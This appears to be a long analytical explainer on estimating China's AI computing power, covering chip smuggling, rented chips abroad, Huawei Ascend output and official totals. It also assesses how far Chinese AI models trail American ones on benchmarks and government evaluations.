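These are some of the best records on whether restricted chips reach China, because the buyer names the chip, the price and the supplier, but they are of little use for estimating how many do. Fifty-six chips are about 0.01% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in over two years. Universities are small customers, and private companies don't have to publish their purchases. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

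A purchase doesn't prove smuggling either. The records in Baptista's review contain little about where the chips came from. China bought almost 200,000 A100s before the US restricted them in October 2022, so the four that Wuhan University of Technology bought this year may be old stock. H200s are harder to judge now that the US licenses some sales. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have entered mainland China since December 2025, although Stan had found in September that licensed chips were not being shipped. A supplier could have broken the rules by reselling some of these to Northwestern Polytechnical, without anyone smuggling them across a border. Buying an H100 is stronger evidence of smuggling, because the US restricted that chip before Nvidia could sell it widely in China.

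Some of the contracts are rentals, such as two seven-month contracts that Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed in January for access to servers with eight H200s each. The records don't show where the servers are, so it is unclear whether to count the chips as inside China or as remote access to chips in another country, such as Malaysia.

Company documents can also reveal rented chips. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, an online liquor seller's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, and that company now rents them out in China to the AI developer Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the filings. A tracker that followed only AI companies and cloud providers would probably not have looked at the drone distributor or the liquor seller.

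### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Grunewald explains that remote access is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. The January 2026 licensing policy is stricter for the chips it covers, requiring exporters to prevent blacklisted organizations and military users from accessing them remotely.

The rule depends on ownership, so analysts need to know who controls the companies that rent out the chips. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's owners through a network of companies and found that some may have ties to China. Alibaba, a Megaspeed customer, also reportedly lent it money with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, exports to its data centers would have needed licenses even if every chip had stayed in Southeast Asia.

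ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria listed known projects and gave each a range. The largest is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle, and others belong to Tencent and Alibaba. Zakaria added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, based on tender documents and news reports. The model then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered projects.

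Like the detection rate, the multiplier is weak because no one can observe what it is supposed to measure. ChinaTalk considers smaller cloud companies the least understood part, because many have had requests from Chinese customers and outsiders don't know how many of the companies accepted. The published range also seems too narrow for the most uncertain part of ChinaTalk's total, since the high estimate is only three times the low one, compared with seven times for smuggled chips.

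Outsiders also can't easily tell how useful a chip abroad is to a Chinese company. ChinaTalk argues that delays over long distances probably prevent large-scale training on these chips. A reader replied that distance should not stop a company from training a model in a foreign data center, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader has a point about distance, because the chips in a cluster must exchange data constantly but the engineers who run it can be anywhere. Other customers may also use these chips, so Chinese companies may use less capacity than they could rent.

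Grunewald writes that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute, and ChinaTalk's median estimates imply about 52%. The split between smuggled and rented chips is also uncertain. If the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips turn out to be in Southeast Asia, they will drop out of the smuggling estimate, but China can still use any that Alibaba rents. China's total compute would then hardly change, even though the evidence for a very large smuggling case would have disappeared.

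## How many AI chips does China make, and how much computing power does it have in all?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-designed chips provide almost a third of China's compute. Most of these chips are Huawei's, sold under the name Ascend. Huawei doesn't publish how many it makes, so analysts estimate the number from the available silicon dies, factory capacity and memory.

### What teardowns show

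In a teardown, a laboratory opens a chip, photographs the die (the piece of silicon that does the calculations) under a microscope, and compares its features with those of chips from known factories. In September 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights did a teardown of the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. It found that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made the processor with a 7-nanometer process, which the 2022 US export controls had aimed to prevent.

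In 2024 TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, explain that TSMC had officially made such dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo. The newer 910C combines two dies. In 2025 TechInsights found TSMC dies in it too, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

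Teardowns are some of the most reliable evidence in this field, because another laboratory can open the same type of chip and check. But a few samples can't show how many chips exist or what share of them contain TSMC dies. Technical documents can help in estimating a chip's speed, but they don't show how many chips exist either. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET compared the documentation for two generations of the Ascend 910 and more than 20 servers that use them, and found that the newer chip was faster although fewer of its cores were active.

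### From wafers to finished chips

Factories make dies on round silicon wafers, and some of the dies don't work. The share that does is the yield. Analysts can then calculate:

Finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

If SMIC used 5,000 wafers a month for Ascends and each wafer held 80 dies, it would make 4.8 million dies a year. With a yield of 30%, 1.44 million would work, enough for 720,000 910Cs, which use two dies each. With a yield of 50%, there would be enough for 1.2 million. Mizuho Securities put the 910C's yield at about 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Blablová and Rahman cite reports of yields below 50% at SMIC, compared with 90% at TSMC.

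The number of wafers is just as uncertain. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to make 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, but SMIC also uses that capacity for phone processors and other companies' AI chips.

For 2024 and 2025, Huawei's stock of TSMC dies mattered more. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained over 2.9 million of them, and Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of over 2 million. By SemiAnalysis's figures, all the Ascend chips Huawei made in those two years needed only about 2 million dies. TSMC could in principle have supplied all of these dies, so Huawei's output in that period is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

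SemiAnalysis considered memory the tightest limit on production. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung alone sent 7 million in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis therefore forecast that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it could smuggle in more memory.

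### Did Huawei make 200,000 chips in 2025 or 800,000?

Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. Most other estimates were several times higher. Epoch AI collected some of them, including one from the research firm Bernstein.

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend chips | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
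| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 at most | Production capacity |
| Mizuho, May 2025 | 700,000 | Expected shipments, including the old 910A |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | Production, half 910B and half 910C |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | Production, including chips with TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | about 800,000 | A synthesis of other analysts' figures |

These figures all count finished chips, so confusing dies with chips doesn't explain the gap. Other figures are easy to misread this way. According to a news report reposted on the forum SemiWiki, Huawei plans to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies in all. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million of those dies, at two each, leaving 400,000 for other models. Taking 1.6 million as the number of chips would therefore give a count that is far too high.

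The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei could make about 750,000 advanced chips, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. That isn't an estimate of Huawei's output in 2025. Two million TSMC dies, at two per 910C, would also give 750,000 chips if a quarter of the 910Cs failed in assembly.

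Epoch AI suggests that Kessler's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. That would explain much of the gap, but Kessler's reported statement didn't include that restriction. 200,000 is almost certainly too low as a count of all Ascend chips, since Huawei had enough foreign dies and memory to make several times as many.

The case for 800,000 exactly is weaker. Epoch AI has since extended its series, and Cottier and Bye use it to report cumulative sales of 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI followed SemiAnalysis in choosing its number of 910Cs for 2025, mainly because SemiAnalysis's work was the most detailed, so its series doesn't independently confirm SemiAnalysis's figure. The sales figure is possible given the memory supply, though this is only a partial check. The 907,000 910Cs would have needed about 7.3 million of the 13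 million stacks, leaving some for the 910Bs and for other companies' chips.

Huawei's own statements also point to large volumes. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that its chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei has an interest in saying so, and US controls had by then blocked most of Nvidia's sales there. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei also admitted it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

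SemiAnalysis's forecast of a decline in 2026 now looks wrong. Epoch AI's series implies Huawei sold about 257,000 910Cs in the first quarter alone, nearly as many as SemiAnalysis thought Chinese memory could support all year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. If they are right, Huawei had more foreign memory left than SemiAnalysis thought, or Chinese memory production grew faster than it expected. But their figure is also an estimate, and Huawei hasn't published a count to check it against.

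### What company accounts add

Publicly traded Chinese chipmakers have to disclose more than Huawei does. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. To estimate how many were Siyuan 590s, its AI chip for data centers, Epoch AI divided Cambricon's small revenue from other chips by their estimated price and subtracted the result, about 7,200 chips, from the total. That left about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, in addition to about 25,000 in 2024.

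ChinaTalk counted 170,000 Cambricon chips, about a quarter more than Epoch AI's two-year total, though ChinaTalk may have included older models. Share prospectuses could provide similar checks on smaller companies. ChinaTalk's counts for several of these companies stop in mid-2025 and are probably too low by now.

Figures from American companies are a harder test of Epoch AI's counting method. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and Amazon then disclosed about 1.4 million. The errors were much smaller for Nvidia, which publishes detailed revenue figures. Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, and Nvidia counted 3 million. An error as large as the one for Amazon would not be surprising for Huawei, which discloses less than either company.

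### Adding up China's compute

ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate, by Aqib Zakaria, has four parts:

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

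Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Among Chinese-designed chips, Huawei's provide the computing power of about 701,000 Nvidia H100s. Alibaba is next, with 470,000 much weaker chips equivalent to 70,500 H100s. Zakaria took the Huawei numbers from Epoch AI, which relied on SemiAnalysis for the 910C, so a mistake by SemiAnalysis about that chip would carry over into the estimate of China's total.

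Zakaria got the overall range by adding up the low ends and the high ends separately, as for smuggled chips. If the errors are unrelated, this range is also too wide and should be roughly 2.2 to 4 million, unless the range for rented chips is itself too narrow. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise the total only to about 3.1 million. The count also includes chips that have since burned out.

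### The estimate from demand

Nick Corvino's companion estimate for ChinaTalk starts from the work that Chinese chips do:

1. Running AI models for users takes about 237,000 H100e working around the clock. The largest single item is use by companies, at about 50,000, which Corvino set at 40% of the American level.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for this work.
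3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino assumed that training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilization, which means another 128,000 H100e.
4. Together these make a minimum of about 558,000 H100e.
5. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The last step multiplies the result by five, on the assumption that it is 20% of the total. Corvino says the 20% comes from conversations and other people's estimates. The total would be 1.9 million if the share were 30%, and 5.6 million if it were 10%.

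Step 5 also seems to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. At an average moment, 237,000 chips would be working for users and about 34,000 on training, or 271,000 in total. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million chips, half of Corvino's total. Corvino's calculation works if the 20% means the share of chips in service, but then four out of five Chinese AI chips would be in transit, in reserve or otherwise out of service. That is hard to reconcile with Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, which describes compute shortages at Chinese companies.

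The near-perfect match between Zakaria's and Corvino's totals is mostly luck, since Corvino could have reached anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million with values he considered plausible. Because the two worked separately, their agreement is still some evidence against a true total as far off as 300,000 or 20 million, but it is little help in choosing between 2 million and 4 million.

### China's official figure

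The Chinese government publishes its own total. A vice minister of industry said in January 2026 that China's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,590 exaflops in 2025, China Daily (2026) reported. The speech that a ChinaTalk reader found contains the same figure.

The figure for China's total computing power counts 16-bit operations, according to a June report from China's National Data Administration (高, 2026, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*). An H100 does 989 × 10¹² of these per second, so China's total equals about 1.6 million H100s.

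The official figure is best compared with the first three parts of ChinaTalk's estimate, because chips rented abroad aren't in China. Those parts add up to 1.8 million H100e, about 13% more than the official figure, which is close for two such different methods. If data center operators don't report smuggled chips to the government, those chips should be left out too, which lowers ChinaTalk's total to 1.37 million, less than the official figure. The government doesn't publish a list of the chips or buildings it counted, so outsiders can't tell which comparison is right.

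Later announcements put the total at 1,882 exaflops in March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026), 2,185 in June (周 and 唐, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, 2026) and 2,592 in September (周 and 赵, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026). 周 and 赵 also give annual growth of 146%, which implies about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025. Gu (2025) gives the figure for June 2025 in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*.

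| End of | Exaflops | Added in the quarter | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | – | 0.8 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 266 | 1.1 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | 2.6 million |

China's reported computing power jumped by the equivalent of about 540,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than the 530,000 that Epoch AI estimates for all the chips Huawei made that year. Operators may have switched on many chips that they had bought earlier, and the government may also have started counting more data centers. *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (IT之家, 2026) reports that a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in July 2026 that 70% of the country's computing resources were in a unified national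 database. If officials are still adding data centers to their records, some of the reported growth may come from better counting.

谷 reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had forecast 1,037 exaflops of computing power in China for 2025. That is about two-thirds of the later official figure.

Local figures are harder to reconcile with the national total. Jiangsu had 65.5 exaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). The Beijing government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives the capital 60 exaflops. If the national total of 1,590 exaflops were spread evenly over mainland China's 31 provinces and regions, each would have 51. It would be strange for two leading regions to be so close to the average, so the local figures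 probably count different facilities or use a different number format from the national one.

### How much has the total grown?

By the official count, China added the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in the first nine months of 2026. Huawei alone probably couldn't have supplied that, because its expected 1.5 million chips for the whole year equal 0.75 to 1.1 million H100s, depending on the mix of models. With chips from other Chinese makers, smuggling and some imports, the official increase is plausible but near the top of what the known supply could support.

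Adding ChinaTalk's spring estimate of rented chips to the official September figure gives about 3.6 million H100e. This update is rough because it mixes two methods and leaves out any growth in rented chips since the spring.

A large stock of Nvidia chips may also soon add to the total. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so this stock is larger than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's estimate. Whether these chips already count toward China's total depends on the definition a tracker uses.

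### What H100 equivalents leave out

All these totals treat compute as a single quantity, which is especially misleading for the H20 because of its fast memory. To generate an answer, a chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, and this often limits its speed more than the calculations do. An H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.3 for an H100. ChinaTalk counts China's H20s as 224,000 H100e, but by memory speed they equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many.

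The number format used to measure speed also affects these estimates. Somala and Bye rate Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, at half an H100, although Cottier and Bye rate the older 910C at 0.76 of an H100. Huawei's newer designs emphasize shorter number formats, such as 4-bit, which a unit based on 8-bit speed doesn't capture. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C when it set up its series, so it assumed twice the 16-bit speed.

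Training a large model also requires chips to exchange data constantly. In ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, Corvino compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the most powerful ones in a few data centers. The other has about 7 million mostly weak chips, and Corvino argues that it couldn't train the next generation of frontier models because the chips would spend too much time waiting for one another. The example illustrates why a national total can overstate what a country with many weak chips can do.

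Software and reliability problems further reduce the performance of Chinese chips in practice. In tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% based on its specifications. Blablová and Rahman also note that developers complain that Huawei's software crashes and is poorly documented, and that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

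Finally, totals of computing power include idle chips as well as busy ones. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the Chinese government research institute CAICT, found that use of AI computing centers varied widely and that those led by local governments or state firms had particular room for improvement. In June 2026, servers filled 71.4% of the rack space in China's computing facilities, but that figure also covers ordinary computing, and installed servers may still be idle.

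Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Trackers could use both measures for China to show how much of any gap with the United States comes from the choice of unit.

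## Can outsiders tell how capable Chinese AI models are?

Outsiders can test China's open-weight models instead of inferring their quality from other evidence. They can give a Chinese model and an American one the same tasks, and repeat someone else's test if the result looks wrong. The best-known developers of these models are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen).

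Outsiders can test a model without its developer's permission. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had GLM 5.3 attack the Firefox browser in a closed test environment. The model broke into six recent versions without human help, for about $1,000 each.

The largest models are expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. A volunteer can pay a hosting company to run the model, but has to trust that the company set it up properly.

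### Measuring the gap in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress because strong models soon get nearly everything right, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many. For each benchmark, it estimates a difficulty (the capability a model needs to score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). It then gives each model the capability score that best fits all of its results, even if the models were tested on different benchmarks.

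Analysts usually express the gap between Chinese and American models as the time since American models reached the level Chinese models have now. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, shows how much estimates of a model's capability depend on the method. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines test results into its own index, ranked it among the world's best models. Axios (2026) went further with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, with an estimated score of 155.5 (90% CI 153.9 to 158.2).

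scaling01 also asked how long Chinese models would need to match Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April. The estimate was about 11 months after that announcement, with a range of nine to 14. This is a forecast, while the other figures compare models that already exist.

| Chinese model | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | US government tests | about 8 months |
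| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US government tests | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, estimated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The gap between American and Chinese models has widened since the summer. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), American models held all of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index on December 8. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and GLM-5.4 scored 42. In January the gap between the two countries' best models was only 4 points.

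Some of that change comes from the index itself, which now gives 60% of its weight to questions that aren't public. But new models also widened the gap from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

Reports from the same week can still disagree. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. If Fable 5.2 were the benchmark, Kimi would have 53 or 54 points, well above the best Chinese score. EconoTimes probably used the scores of older American models.

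ECI points don't convert reliably into months either. Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, about 18 points above the estimate for Kimi K3. Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 18 points would take about 16 months, but American models made that gain in about nine.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence for the 6%, while *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. On a test scored out of 100, the gap shrinks as both countries' models approach the maximum. If one model scores 96 and another 93, they differ by about 3%, but the second makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

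### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published some of the most detailed tests of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a simpler relative of the ECI's method:

Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

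CAISI reports capability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. The gap to the best American models varied a lot from one benchmark to another:

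| Benchmark | Task | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High school competition mathematics | Yes | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | Yes | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 32% | 39% | 71% |
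| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Mostly not | 46% | – | 79% |

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old, not eight. CAISI repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA Diamond and got the same result, so neither side seems to have made a basic error. Their estimates differ mainly because they chose different benchmarks. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its choice more trustworthy than a developer's selection for a product launch.

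*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on the model's hacking skills a week after it was announced. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On another benchmark, models had to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

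These results are consistent with the public rankings, because the rankings mostly measured other skills. Kimi K3 beat every American model in Arena's tests of building web pages. A model can be at the frontier in one field and many months behind in another, which a single number for "the gap" doesn't show.

### Why test results differ

In the table, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark and 34 points behind on PortBench, the private one. DeepSeek may have done better on the public benchmark because its training data included the questions or very similar ones. But CAISI also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, and its scores were nearly the same as DeepSeek's on both the public benchmark (73%) and PortBench (41%). PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The hacking challenges also show a large gap, and they are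 public.

Kimi K3 came second on a private Artificial Analysis test of long office tasks, so training on public questions can't explain all of its good results. But outsiders can't repeat a test when its questions are private, so anyone can check CAISI's result on GPQA Diamond but they have to trust its result on PortBench.

The conditions of a test can matter as much as the questions:

- CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower, a bigger difference than the gap between the models.
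- Testers limit how much text a model may produce while working. CAISI thinks its limits are one reason its SWE-Bench scores are lower than other testers' scores.
- CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards turned off, to measure what they could do at most. Ordinary users can't get those versions, so the gap between the models people can actually use may be smaller.

Even the same tester can get different results for the same model. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at about 21% on the browser benchmark in early July and 24% later that month, so a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

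Repeating a test shows how consistently a model succeeds. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did it in six and seven. Someone who ran the test only once could have concluded either that Kimi K3 could do it or that it couldn't. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

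CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the answer. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary as saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Politics can also delay results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the department for months. Independent estimates broadly agree with CAISI's. The British institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder, and the blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was six months behind.

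### What did DeepSeek's $5.6 million pay for?

A true number can mislead readers who don't know what it covers. In December 2024, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gave a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million H800 GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The report stated that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips.

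A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and it became worldwide news. Many articles put the cost of R1, or of all of DeepSeek's work, at about $6 million and compared that with the billions American companies were spending on data centers. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Some articles made the opposite mistake by presenting the $1.6 billion as the "real" cost of the model. The servers could be used for years, for many models and for the hedge fund's own work.

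| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Renting chips for V3's final training run |
| $294,000 | Renting chips for the further training that turned V3 into R1 |
| $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost of all the servers |

A fairer comparison is with the training cost of a similar American model. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper rather than hundreds of times cheaper.

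Outsiders could also check whether DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was possible. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in 2.788 million chip-hours, each H800 would have had to average about 340 trillion operations per second, or 17% of its peak 8-bit speed. That is low enough to make the claim believable. The check isn't fully independent, because DeepSeek supplied the amount of training text. It also can't show which chips DeepSeek used.

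The $294,000 comes from a paper on R1 that DeepSeek published in Nature in September 2025. In it, DeepSeek also acknowledged owning A100 chips and using them in preparatory work. Neither paper gave the company's total spending, so they didn't confirm or refute SemiAnalysis's estimate.

### Copying from American models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder reported that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. Anthropic has said it traced such activity to Chinese companies. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributed to their models' capabilities.

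A distilled model can do the tasks it is scored on, but its score can mislead people about how well it would do on tasks its developer didn't copy, and about how fast the developer could advance without an American model to learn from.

The Decoder considers Kimi K3's weak hacking results consistent with distillation, but they would also be consistent with the company not training its model much on hacking. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025, and listed distillation as one possible reason. Other possible reasons were that catching up is easier than leading, that developers train for the skills that well-known benchmarks measure, and that the comparison picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

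American companies have since made distillation harder. If Chinese progress then slows, that would be some evidence that distillation had mattered. But Huxiu also blames the recent gap on a shortage of chips, so it will be difficult to separate the two causes.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Public tests compare only the models that companies choose to release. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies may also have better models in-house, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models could be larger or smaller than the gap between the released ones.

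Military models are even harder to assess. CNAS argued in 2026 that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that power consumption and delays had prevented wide deployment. CNAS used public models as a stand-in for military ones, but an army could train an open-weight model further on secret data, and outsiders could not test the result.

Chinese companies could also stop publishing weights. Stanford HAI found that government support had played a substantial role in the growth of open-weight models and was not guaranteed to continue. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025, though NDTV reported that the company planned to release those of Qwen3.8 Max, which it described as second only to Claude Fable 5.

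Outsiders can still test a closed model over the internet if the company sells access, but the company can change or withdraw the model or block testers. The Kimi K3 evaluation suggests how testing without the weights can limit what outsiders learn. The two governments tested the model before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights, 11 days after the announcement. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their hacking tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on one benchmark.

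### Signs of work before release

Chinese-language sources can show what a developer is working on before there is a model to test. DeepSeek, for example, published the two main design ideas behind V3 in papers in January and May 2024, months before the model came out. A reader of those papers could have seen that the company was serious about making training cheaper, but most forecasters missed it.

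CSET's 2022 pilot project tried to collect such evidence in a database and a prototype "watchboard" meant to warn of important developments. This evidence can show who works on what and which approaches are attracting effort, including ones that benchmarks don't cover, such as brain-inspired AI.

Public information is weak evidence of how capable Chinese AI models are. CSET reported that in 2021 Alibaba announced a model with a trillion parameters and then one with 10 trillion, but size alone is a poor measure of ability. A list of known institutions can also miss newcomers. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, a year after CSET's report, and CSET warned that it might have overlooked something in a provincial laboratory.

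China's registry of AI services is a more regular source. In a proposal on the funding website Manifund (2026), a lawyer who reads Chinese explains that providers of generative AI services must give information to the regulator, pass a security assessment and appear in a public list. The lawyer received $19,650 to publish a monthly summary in English for a year, with a dataset listing each important provider's model, products and their described use. The government publishes about 500 to 800 filings a month, so the grant is about $2 to $3 per filing.

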